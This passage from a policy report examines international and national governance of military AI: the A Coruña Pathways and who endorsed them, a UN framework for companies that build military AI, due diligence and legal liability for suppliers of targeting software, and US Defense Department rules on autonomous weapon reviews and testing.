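Governments were aware of the problem. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who attended five regional consultations before the summit, reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) that participants consistently raised the spread of AI-enabled capabilities to armed groups. The most likely explanation for the omission is that the two aims conflict. Countries with little AI of their own tend to suspect that limits on proliferation are meant to keep them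 behind, and the Seoul drafters had already felt the need to reassure them.

### What the Global Commission had recommended

The drafters at A Coruña could draw on detailed advice from the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry had set up. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission, and its 17 other members included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), appeared five months before the summit.

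The commissioners proposed that TEVV for military AI should be as robust as it is for other safety-critical systems, and should give decision-makers as much confidence as they have in comparable equipment without AI. This benchmark could be checked, because an air force that requires a certain reliability from a missile's guidance system can require the same from a classifier that does a similar job. The commissioners also wanted checks after every significant update, more frequent testing of systems that learn in use, legal audits after deployment, and published national testing standards. They called for evaluation to start at the design stage, with "mandatory risk classification and termination obligations", which would oblige a ministry to stop some projects.

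The Pathways have none of these details. They recommend audit trails in general terms but omit the commission's list of what to record, which included training data, model settings, software patches and the points at which a person intervened. They keep even less of the commission's ideas on incidents. The commission had proposed an international repository of AI incidents and a legally binding agreement to prevent them, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some people at the summit hoped for an incident database, according to Ermert, but the states agreed only on national reporting mechanisms.

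The commissioners had recommended that industry adopt safeguards to stop customers from repurposing general-purpose AI for unlawful uses, and ways to track military repurposing that governments could use when monitoring exports. They also wanted companies to measure error rates across protected groups and tell clients what they need to know about dual-use systems. The states at A Coruña left out repurposing but took up a milder recommendation, inviting companies to address design problems in user interfaces and human-machine interaction. UN representatives at the summit gave the go-ahead for a separate set of voluntary measures for companies.

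The commission was much better at describing the danger of proliferation than at addressing it. GC REAIM explains that open models, software and data are hard to monitor because they are so easy to transfer, and that states and armed groups already combine AI with commercial manufacturing to make cheap attack drones. Yet none of its five core recommendations is about the spread of conventional military AI. The closest measure, tracking repurposed systems, appears in the guidance for industry and is qualified by "as appropriate". The gap in the Pathways was therefore already partly present in the commission's advice.

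RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, finds that two of the five core recommendations reached the summit text. These were to base military AI on law and ethics, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible. States left out a permanent forum for dialogue, an expert network, and a legally binding agreement that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. The commentary finds the nuclear omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. This explains why they would refuse a binding agreement, but not why the Pathways lack even the non-binding sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that Britain, France and the United States had accepted in Seoul.

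### Who endorsed the texts

| Text | Date | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | About 60 a year later | Yes, as sponsor | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | 63 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

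Of the 85 states at A Coruña, 35 signed the declaration on the closing day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had grown to 45 by July. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on it. The United States and China, the two largest military powers, are missing, as are Russia, India and Israel.

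Delegates told Reuters the number was low partly because some governments hesitated to sign joint agreements while relations between the United States and Europe were so uncertain, and partly because others disliked the content. Afina, who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which every government might gain if all accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to keep them. This is a real problem for arms control, but it applies poorly to the Pathways, because a state gives up very little by agreeing to certify its systems "where appropriate".

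Most public explanations for the American and Chinese refusals come from outsiders. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily whose article Geopolitechs summarised, thinks Washington wants to protect its technical lead and avoid writing rules with China. But Jin says the United States refused "binding" rules, and the Pathways are not binding. A simpler explanation is that the American administration had changed since Seoul. The refusal weakens the American case for non-binding norms, which the United States preferred to a treaty at the Geneva review conference of November 2026.

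In China's case, Jin cites the vagueness of "responsible use" and a fear that the rules would lock in the advantage of countries that started early. China also wants room to catch up. Its delegate at the summit, Li Chijiang, nevertheless supported human control of weapons and compliance with IHL, and called for a UN role. China may therefore object less to testing and audit trails than to agreeing on them in a forum that American allies founded. Afina found in the consultations that many other states also prefer the UN for talks between governments. The RSIS commentary calls it misleading to blame the UN track for the poor result, since the same two governments sponsored both processes. But a state can still find it easier to vote for a discussion in New York than to endorse a list of practices in Spain.

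The Political Declaration has no end date and no procedure for leaving, so it formally still stands. Its endorsers agreed to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry it out and to continue meeting. But it has probably lost most of its momentum. The United States, which sponsored it, has since declined to endorse a text with much the same content. The Seoul Blueprint acknowledged the declaration by name, but the Pathways omit it from a list that includes the earlier summit texts, the General Assembly resolutions and the Geneva expert group.

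### Whether the principles add anything to existing law

Critics can fairly object that texts like these tell states to do what the law already requires, in softer language. Liivoja tested part of this objection by comparing seven sets of principles, including the Political Declaration and the Blueprint, with existing international law. The results were mixed. The principle that military AI must be lawful creates no new duty. Several texts call for "appropriate" human involvement or judgement. Liivoja thinks such phrases raise as many questions as they answer, but doubts that a more precise rule could hold for every kind of AI system. The best available formula may be that people must keep whatever control they need to obey the law, which still depends on what existing law requires.

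The charge of dilution is harder to assess. A political text cannot reduce a treaty duty, and Liivoja reads the principle of lawfulness as a sign that the other principles build on the law rather than replace it. The danger is more practical, because officials drawing up a development programme are likely to work from the most recent and most specific document they have. If they read there that they should "consider" a risk assessment, they may forget that a commander who attacks without taking feasible precautions breaks the law. Human Rights Watch raised a similar worry about the Geneva draft.

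On some points, though, the principles go further than the law, mostly in matters for developers. IHL does not expressly require a weapon to be reliable, although it is hard to see how a commander could take proper precautions with an unreliable one. It also does not require a design team to keep records that an auditor can follow. Liivoja's best example is a system that tends to fire on its own side. No rule of IHL protects soldiers from friendly fire, but such a system would plainly fail the Political Declaration's requirement that states guard against unintended behaviour.

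Defenders of the REAIM process say it changes what governments do. During the 2025 consultations, states reported progress since 2024 on national AI strategies, procurement and legal review, and Afina credits the regional meetings with a "catalytic effect". In a tabletop exercise, participants also ranked the assurances they would demand before buying electronic warfare equipment, drone swarms or decision-support software. This is useful practice for officials who have never bought such systems. But this evidence of influence is fairly weak, because the governments were reporting on themselves, UNIDIR ran the consultations, and many ministries would have written an AI strategy anyway.

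The other defence, familiar from the US-Chinese talks on testing, is that common practices make armed forces more predictable and their explanations of accidents easier to believe. GC REAIM cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave American and Soviet crews common rules for close encounters after a series of accidents in the 1960s. But both rivals signed that agreement. South Korea, Ukraine and Pakistan have endorsed the Pathways, while their rivals North Korea, Russia and India have not. The text may make Dutch and Norwegian systems more predictable to each other, but the urgent problem is unpredictability between rivals.

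The Pathways may have more effect through procurement. Many of the 45 endorsing states buy from the same companies, and NATO already uses Maven Smart System, from the American firm Palantir. If several large European buyers required tested use cases and audit trails in their contracts, American suppliers would have to provide them, whether or not the United States endorsed the Pathways. Paragraph 15 already recommends writing TEVV requirements into procurement, which would let buyers enforce them through contracts.

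## The United Nations framework for companies that build military AI

Companies would have to meet such contract terms, but most commitments so far are written for governments. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a project to develop a code for companies. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes a planned set of voluntary principles and practical guidelines that would give companies a "common baseline" and show governments what responsible procurement looks like.

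The two UN bodies launched a programme of work, but UNIDIR does not appear to have published a draft framework or even a list of principles by early December 2026. In late October, Khotcholava (2026) was still arguing in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* that states need such a framework.

The contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others have chosen not to be listed publicly. Contributing does not commit a company to anything or imply that it endorses the result. UNIDIR (2026) reported that, before the launch, companies at the summit met privately to discuss how customers might misuse their products and where assurance falls short. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Companies probably talk more frankly on these terms, but outsiders cannot tell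 who is shaping the text. None of the three named contributors specialises in targeting software, though some of the unlisted ones may.

UNIDIR's outline covers design, data practices, testing and maintenance after deployment. It does not mention the theft of models or their spread to armed groups, so it is unclear whether the finished framework will deal with either.

### The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

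UNIDIR intends to build on the REAIM texts, UN disarmament work, and its most developed source, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed these 31 principles in 2011. They set out states' duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' need for access to a remedy. The principles are not a treaty, but a company's responsibility under them applies whether or not its government enforces it. The official commentary adds that companies should respect IHL in armed conflict.

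How much a company should do depends on how it is involved in the harm. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help repair it. If its product is linked to harm that a customer causes, it should use its leverage, meaning any ability it has to change the customer's behaviour. A supplier that sets an error threshold recklessly low has probably contributed to the wrong strikes that follow. A supplier whose well-tested software is used in an unlawful campaign may at first be only linked to the harm, but that becomes harder to argue if it knows about the campaign and keeps sending updates.

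The principles were written for business in general, and the UN has since applied them to AI. Its human rights office runs B-Tech, a project on technology companies. A UN working group published a report on AI procurement in May 2025. Sanchez-Graells (2025) points out in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that the report addresses organisations that buy AI rather than those that develop it. The UNIDIR framework would cover developers that supply militaries.

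### Due diligence for a supplier of targeting software

Under the Guiding Principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding and dealing with the harm they might do. A hypothetical example is a company whose software combines drone video, phone locations and intelligence reports to recommend buildings for attack.

The company begins by identifying possible harms, preferably before it signs a contract. The principles rank harms by how serious they are, how many people they affect and whether they can be undone. A rare error that kills a family therefore takes priority over a frequent one that delays an analyst's work. The company would look for ways such an error could happen, such as a fighter lending his phone to his sister or an intelligence report describing who lived in the building last year. Companies should also consult the people they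 might harm. This company cannot interview the residents of a future target area, but it can talk to survivors of earlier wars and to the organisations that investigated strikes on them.

Prevention means changing the product or the deal. *Collaboration without over-reliance*, by Bruun and Goussac (2026) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the choices by which suppliers affect compliance with IHL, including decision thresholds, the level of autonomy and the training data. The invented company could display the age of every piece of evidence and refuse to recommend a building on phone data alone. The second measure would shorten the list of targets, and a customer who wants a long list will object. The company has the most leverage before it signs, when it can still refuse the deal.

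Tracking results is much harder, because an army rarely tells its supplier what a strike hit. The company may see only how often analysts accept the software's recommendations. An acceptance rate of 99 per cent could mean the software is excellent or nobody is checking its recommendations. Exercises can help show which. If trainers plant 50 false recommendations and analysts approve 30 of them, human review is catching only 40 per cent of such errors, and the company should not count on it as a safeguard.

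The company should then report what it has done, in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether it was adequate. Military secrecy limits what a supplier can disclose, but it does not justify reporting nothing. The supplier can publish its policy and the number of sales it has refused, and give the classified details to an inspector or a parliamentary committee.

The process is weakest at providing remedy. Bereaved families seldom learn that software played a part in a strike, and they have no practical way to complain to the company that made it. The company can at least preserve its logs, cooperate with investigators, and pay towards compensation if its error contributed to the deaths.

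### When company staff lose protection or face prosecution

Company staff already face legal and physical risks that no voluntary code can remove. In early 2026, Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that provided a wide range of civilian services, according to SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026).

A data centre can become a lawful target through its use, but employees of a private company are normally civilians, who lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to harm one side's military operations or protected people and property, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Ordinary research and production do not qualify. An engineer who improves an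 image classifier at head office remains protected, but one in an operations room who corrects the coordinates for that night's strike probably does not.

Many jobs in military AI fall between these two. A routine security patch looks like ordinary maintenance, but retraining a model to find the particular vehicles targeted in tomorrow's attack could form part of that attack. SIPRI expects suppliers to become more involved during wars, because AI products need constant monitoring and updates and some armies lack the skills to run them alone. More engineers will then do work whose legal status is uncertain. Even those who keep their protection may be killed in a lawful attack on the building they work in, although the attacker must count them when judging proportionality.

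Employees and managers can also face prosecution for helping to commit a war crime. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, and its statute covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required only that the person knew their actions would assist the crime. National courts can also try such cases. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a chemical that it used to make mustard gas.

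A case against a software supplier would be harder to prove, since targeting software has many lawful uses. Due diligence records could help either side, because they may show that managers took precautions but also show what managers knew. For example, a company that files credible reports of unlawful strikes and then delivers the next software update has a record showing that it knew of those reports when it delivered the update.

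### What Common Article 1 requires of buyers and exporters

States have a wider duty under Common Article 1, which opens each of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and commits them "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. In *Military AI and Common Article 1*, Roscini, an international lawyer at the University of Westminster, argues that this duty begins long before an attack. Roscini reads it as a duty of due diligence, under which a state must take all reasonable measures to prevent foreseeable violations but need not guarantee that none occur.

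Roscini thinks this means that a state buying military AI should test the system and review its legality, and repeat both when software updates, retraining or a new environment change how it behaves. Users need training in the specific task they will use it for. The state should also use the procurement contract to make suppliers prove that they have tested the system and reduced the foreseeable risks.

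Roscini argues that a state with AI companies on its territory should require developers by law to assess whether their designs comply with IHL. Before licensing an export, the state must assess whether the buyer is likely to use the system to violate IHL. The same caution applies to giving a party at war technical expertise, operational data or intelligence, which may matter more than the software itself.

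Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. The ICRC and several states hold that a state must use its influence to stop violations by others, even beyond its own jurisdiction. Others reject this, as the US State Department's legal adviser did publicly in 2016. Roscini leaves the question open, but on his account the duty to check a sale applies even under the narrower view, because the exporting company is within the exporting state's jurisdiction. The dispute matters more after delivery, when the question is whether the exporter must press its customer to stop violations.

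The duty is binding, but "reasonable measures" is vague, and Roscini's list is one scholar's interpretation, which states have not agreed to. Courts have also been cautious. In April 2024 the International Court of Justice declined to order Germany to stop exporting arms to Israel, although it reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties at war.

### Who should write the rules for suppliers

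The best case for the UNIDIR framework is practical, since it could give military buyers a common baseline. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* finds that states are each working out how to apply their commitments when they buy AI, without a common vocabulary. It recommends that they publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test protocols, so that companies can design for these requirements from the start. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products. A battalion has no procurement lawyers, and a recognised baseline would save it from writing its own. The marketplace reportedly requires a legal and ethical review of each product, but few details of the review are public.

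Suppliers could write a baseline they already meet. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that consultation can turn into undue influence. States insist that decisions on governance belong to them alone, but formal control helps little if officials cannot tell technical advice from lobbying. The human rights office's role in the UNIDIR project offers some protection. Once a draft appears, a good test will be whether Microsoft would have to change anything to comply. States could also examine the draft at the dialogues on military AI planned for Geneva in 2027 and 2028.

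Bruun and Goussac also worry that states will leave compliance with IHL to companies that know little about it. They found hardly any references to IHL on the websites and recruitment pages of firms including Palantir, Anduril, Helsing and Lockheed Martin. This is weak evidence, because a company can employ good lawyers without advertising them. Their stronger argument is that the lawfulness of an attack depends on how and where an army uses a system, which the supplier does not control. States should therefore never let a supplier's certificate of good conduct replace their own checks.

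Campaigners want much stricter limits. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on AI for the use of force, including decision-support systems, until international rules and effective safeguards exist, and for companies to stop supplying such systems in the meantime. On this view, the invented targeting company should withdraw its product rather than refine its due diligence. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* also examines companies further up the supply chain, such as Nvidia and Cisco, whose chips and networks armed forces rely on. UNIDIR's drafters will have to decide whether their framework covers these suppliers.

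The difficulty of tracking harm and providing remedy supports Privacy International's position. The practical objection is that states have no agreed date for new rules, and the most careful suppliers would probably leave the market first. But that objection has limits, since it could be used to excuse almost any sale. The Guiding Principles already offer a middle course, in which a company that lacks the leverage to prevent severe harm should consider ending the relationship. A framework that follows them would have to specify when a supplier should refuse or stop, which UNIDIR has not yet done publicly.

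### Turning the code into contract terms

A buyer can put the framework's expectations into a contract without waiting for the UN text. It would do better to turn each expectation into a specific duty with a penalty for breach than to write "the supplier shall follow the framework", because a court would struggle to enforce a document full of "should". *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) recommends model clauses for this purpose and identifies many of the subjects they should cover. The terms and deadlines below are illustrative.

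| Expectation | Possible contract term | If the supplier breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept scrutiny | The buyer or its chosen evaluator may test every version and inspect data records and change logs. No remote update goes live without the buyer's approval. | The buyer withholds payment and keeps the previous version. |
| Report failures | The supplier gives notice within 24 hours of finding a fault that could produce a wrong target, and names the affected versions. | The supplier pays a fixed sum for each day of delay. |
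| Retire the system safely | The supplier deletes the buyer's data and any model trained on it, revokes credentials, ends remote access and documents each step. | The supplier loses a deposit and pays for an independent inspection. |

The audit clause has to cover updates because many suppliers now sell AI as a service and change it continuously through the cloud, so test results soon go out of date. The right to audit is also of little use without people who can carry out the audits, so SIPRI wants states to maintain their own testing capacity or use evaluators they trust.

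Secrecy can make it difficult for a supplier with several military customers to notify them all of incidents. For example, one army's classified logs might show that the software mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in heavy rain, but the supplier may not be free to tell another army where it learned this. Both contracts should therefore allow the supplier to share the fault and the version number without naming the customer or the operation.

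At the end of a system's life, deleting the original data is not enough, because a model fine-tuned on it may retain some of the information. Argüello also wants the parties to retire hardware and prevent outsiders from reusing models and settings. But thorough deletion could destroy evidence of a war crime, so the buyer should first take a sealed copy of the logs.

These penalties work only if the buyer is able to use them. Argüello warns that a state may think it is buying a capability when it is "importing dependency". An army with no replacement for its targeting software will not terminate the contract during a war, however badly the supplier behaves. A threat to withhold payments and deposits is more credible.

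Buyers in a hurry may also leave out the difficult clauses. The EU's model clauses for civilian AI come in a demanding version and a light one, which has no default terms on audit or corrective action. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells expects most purchases to use the light version. UNIDIR could avoid this by publishing clauses that apply unless the buyer deletes them. But only the buyer and the supplier could enforce the contract, so a ministry that didn't want to know about a fault could waive the notice, and the civilians at risk would have no say.

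## Testing and approval in the US and UK defence ministries

A ministry can waive the duties in a supplier's contract, so its own rules matter as much as its suppliers' promises. In the United States and Britain, internal rules determine which AI projects go ahead, what tests they must pass and who approves them. Unlike the REAIM commitments, these rules bind the officials who run a programme. But a ministry can rewrite them, as President Trump ordered the Pentagon to do in June 2026.

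### Which American weapons need senior approval

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which updates a directive from 2012. The current text covers the design, development, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system.

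Unlike an autonomous weapon, a semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials, twice, unless they fall under an exemption. Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary purchasing process, so a great deal depends on the classification. These invented examples show roughly where the lines fall:

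| Weapon or software | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank the operator picked | No | Semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target |
| Munition that searches an area for any tank of one model | Yes | A model of tank is a class of targets, not a "specific target group" |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor supervises | No | Exempt as supervised local defence against objects |
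| Sentry gun at a base that fires at people by itself | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects |
| Device that disables drones' electronics by itself | No | Exempt as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Separate software that ranks buildings for a targeting officer | No | Probably not a weapon system at all |

The exclusion in the last row is a large gap, since much of the current argument about military AI concerns decision-support software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring decision-support software under the directive, but it would also bring in many ordinary databases and communications links.

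The boundary between the top two rows is also unclear in practice. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of tanks. Aerial reconnaissance spotted the formation 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is uncertain whether the drones are still attacking the group the commander selected. A developer who adds a search function for this situation may turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

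Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The directive does not define the phrase. Tan recounts that American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. It is sensible not to set the same level for a missile interceptor and a drone swarm, but without a definition a design team has to guess what its reviewers will accept.

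### The two reviews

If a company offers the US Army the munition in the second row, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it at a first review before "formal development". For most programmes, formal development starts after the preliminary design review.

Three named officials have to verify that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The munition must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or break off or ask for instructions. Its safety features, tamper protection and cybersecurity must make failures less likely and less harmful. The army also needs a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to fool the sensors.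 These rules require early attention to safety much more firmly than anything in the REAIM texts, because the three officials can refuse approval before the army commits most of the money.

The next review comes before fielding, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes over from the research under secretary. Plans are no longer enough, and the army must have demonstrated that its soldiers can use the munition with appropriate judgement and within the law of war. It must also have tested performance and reliability under realistic conditions, shown that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and set up monitoring for changes in its data, use and surroundings. A full legal review replaces the preliminary one. "Fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use, so the army cannot avoid the review by calling a wartime deployment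 an experiment.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. If the company retrained the munition to find trucks, the old approval would almost certainly not cover it. A monthly software update is harder to judge, and the directive sets no measure of "substantially". A working group of government staff can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the service that owns the weapon asks.

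The testing rules cover more weapons than the reviews do. Even exempt and semi-autonomous weapons must pass hardware and software checks, repeated cyber tests, and trials in realistic conditions. After the initial operational tests, engineers must test each change to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features. If an update gives the software a new operating state, such as a mode for flying without satellite navigation, testers must find out how the weapon behaves in that state.

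The directive sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and reducing failures means bringing unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. Since the tolerable failure rate determines how many trials a developer needs, two developers could follow the same wording and run very different tests. The directive does require the research under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

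In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews. The waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require the department to tell Congress or the public about it.

The directive does even less to limit proliferation. It requires foreign sales to follow existing procedures on technology security and disclosure, and sets no new limits on who may buy. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revised text, like its predecessor, does nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons.

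### How often the senior review has been used

A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria in seven years, or the department had waived the review for those that did. The first explanation is plausible because the exemptions cover defensive systems that armed forces already had, and developers could avoid the review by keeping an operator in the loop.

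Outsiders cannot tell what has happened since. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss whether particular weapons had been through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A government may have good reasons to hide a weapon's capabilities from an enemy, but it could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year without revealing those capabilities. The public evidence does not show that the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon.

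### The ordered rewrite and the new command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

Annual review is reasonable for a rule about software that changes every few months. The memorandum aims for speed, but its terms also include testing AI systems for security and reliability, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The worry is about what a hurried rewrite might remove. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops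 at risk. Gallego (2026) asked what the department would do to reduce the danger if it accelerated fielding or compressed testing. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support software.

Congress could remove the matter from the Pentagon's control by putting the review into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would do so. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes requirements for human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. The repository would go further than the reporting clause in the A Coruña text because it would collect incidents in one place. The House committee's version was shorter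 and left more to the Pentagon's discretion. As of December, the text under consideration in the House, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill.

Putting the directive into law would protect it from a hasty rewrite but also preserve its weaknesses. Tsotniashvili, one of the experts in Small Wars Journal (2026), called the Senate provision a step forward that needs accountability mechanisms for human oversight to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

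Meanwhile the Pentagon is building a command to field these weapons faster. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial capability. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

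The command does not replace Directive 3000.09, which applies to all combatant commands and requires them to get approval before modifying an exempt weapon beyond its exemption. The Senate bill would permit a similar robotics command, whose commander would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. The same officer would then be responsible for getting drones to the troops quickly and for finding out whether they work. It would be safer to give the testing to someone who is not responsible for delivery. The bill would, however, improve on the directive by requiring rules on testing and human oversight before prototyping begins, which is earlier than the directive's first review.

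### How testers are told to work

The directive requires realistic tests but does not explain how to run them on a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for the government teams that must run such tests. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are building a system and can still change it. Operational testing comes later, to check whether ordinary soldiers can use the system effectively in realistic conditions.

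The guidebook starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can alter a model's output, its behaviour depends in complicated ways on its training data, and people can't read its parameters the way they read code.

Its main remedy is to bring testers in early. In a traditional programme, the test team might receive a finished radar and a list of requirements. With a learned model, testers should help write requirements they can check, and they should examine the training data before training begins. If every picture of an enemy launcher comes from a summer exercise, testers can easily point this out in the first month. If they discover it after two years, developers may have to collect new data, retrain the model and repeat the trials.

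The testers then work outwards from the model to the whole system. The guidebook draws on earlier test frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which divide the work into four areas: the model alone, its integration with other equipment, its use by people, and its performance in operations. Testing beyond the model matters because good components can make a poor system. Suppose that a model recognises 95 per cent of launchers in clean images, a data link delivers 90 per cent of its alerts in time, and operators correctly act on 90 per cent of those they receive. If these figures are independent, the system finds and acts on only 77 per cent of launchers (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90). A commander who relied on the supplier's figure of 95 per cent, which is accurate for the model, would overestimate the system's performance.

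Formal methods are the guidebook's most technical recommendation. They use mathematics to prove that software has a property in every case within stated limits, where an ordinary test checks one case at a time. For an image classifier *f* and a particular picture *x*, engineers might try to prove that

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *x′* in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than ε

If the proof succeeds, no disturbance of that size can change the label, even one an enemy designs. But the proof covers only that picture and small changes to its pixels. It does not show that the original label was right, and it does not cover larger changes, such as the difference between a tank in the open and the same tank under a camouflage net, which is much more than ε. Nobody can write a formula for "tank" that a prover could check the model against.

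Proof is more useful for the simpler software around the model. Engineers can prove, for example, that the release mechanism never fires when the navigation system reports a position outside the permitted area. If an enemy feeds the navigation system false signals, the weapon may strike the wrong place even though the proof holds. The guidebook also covers run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks a complex component and switches to a safer backup when the component leaves its permitted limits. A monitor can enforce a boundary or a speed limit quite well, but it cannot easily detect that the model has misclassified a bus as a troop carrier.

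Testing continues after a system is fielded, as part of what the guidebook calls a "campaign of learning". This requires testers, instruments and access to data for as long as the system is in service.

All this is guidance, so a programme manager can ignore it without breaking a rule unless the directive or another binding policy requires the same thing. The first edition also leaves most of its guidance on generative AI to later editions, a serious omission for developers who adapt foundation models. Congress has addressed part of that gap. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

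### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. It is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an independent evaluator of its weapons. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and assesses the results. A major programme cannot normally go into full production until the director has reported on it to the defence secretary and Congress. The director cannot veto production, but the Pentagon cannot easily hide an unfavourable report because Congress receives it too.

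In May 2025 Hegseth ended the office's contractor support and cut its staff from 94 to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. The official reason was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Liang reports that a year later the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request.

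Operational testing continues after the cuts because the services still have their own test agencies. Those agencies are separate from the programme managers, but each belongs to the service that wants the weapon. The Pentagon may be right that some of the office's work duplicated theirs. But the directive relies on DOT&E to set standards for realistic tests, decide what data the services collect after fielding, and judge whether systems have met the standard. The Senate bill would give it more to do. With half the staff, DOT&E cannot examine a growing number of autonomous weapons as closely as before, particularly if the software in each one changes every month.

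### Britain's JSP 936

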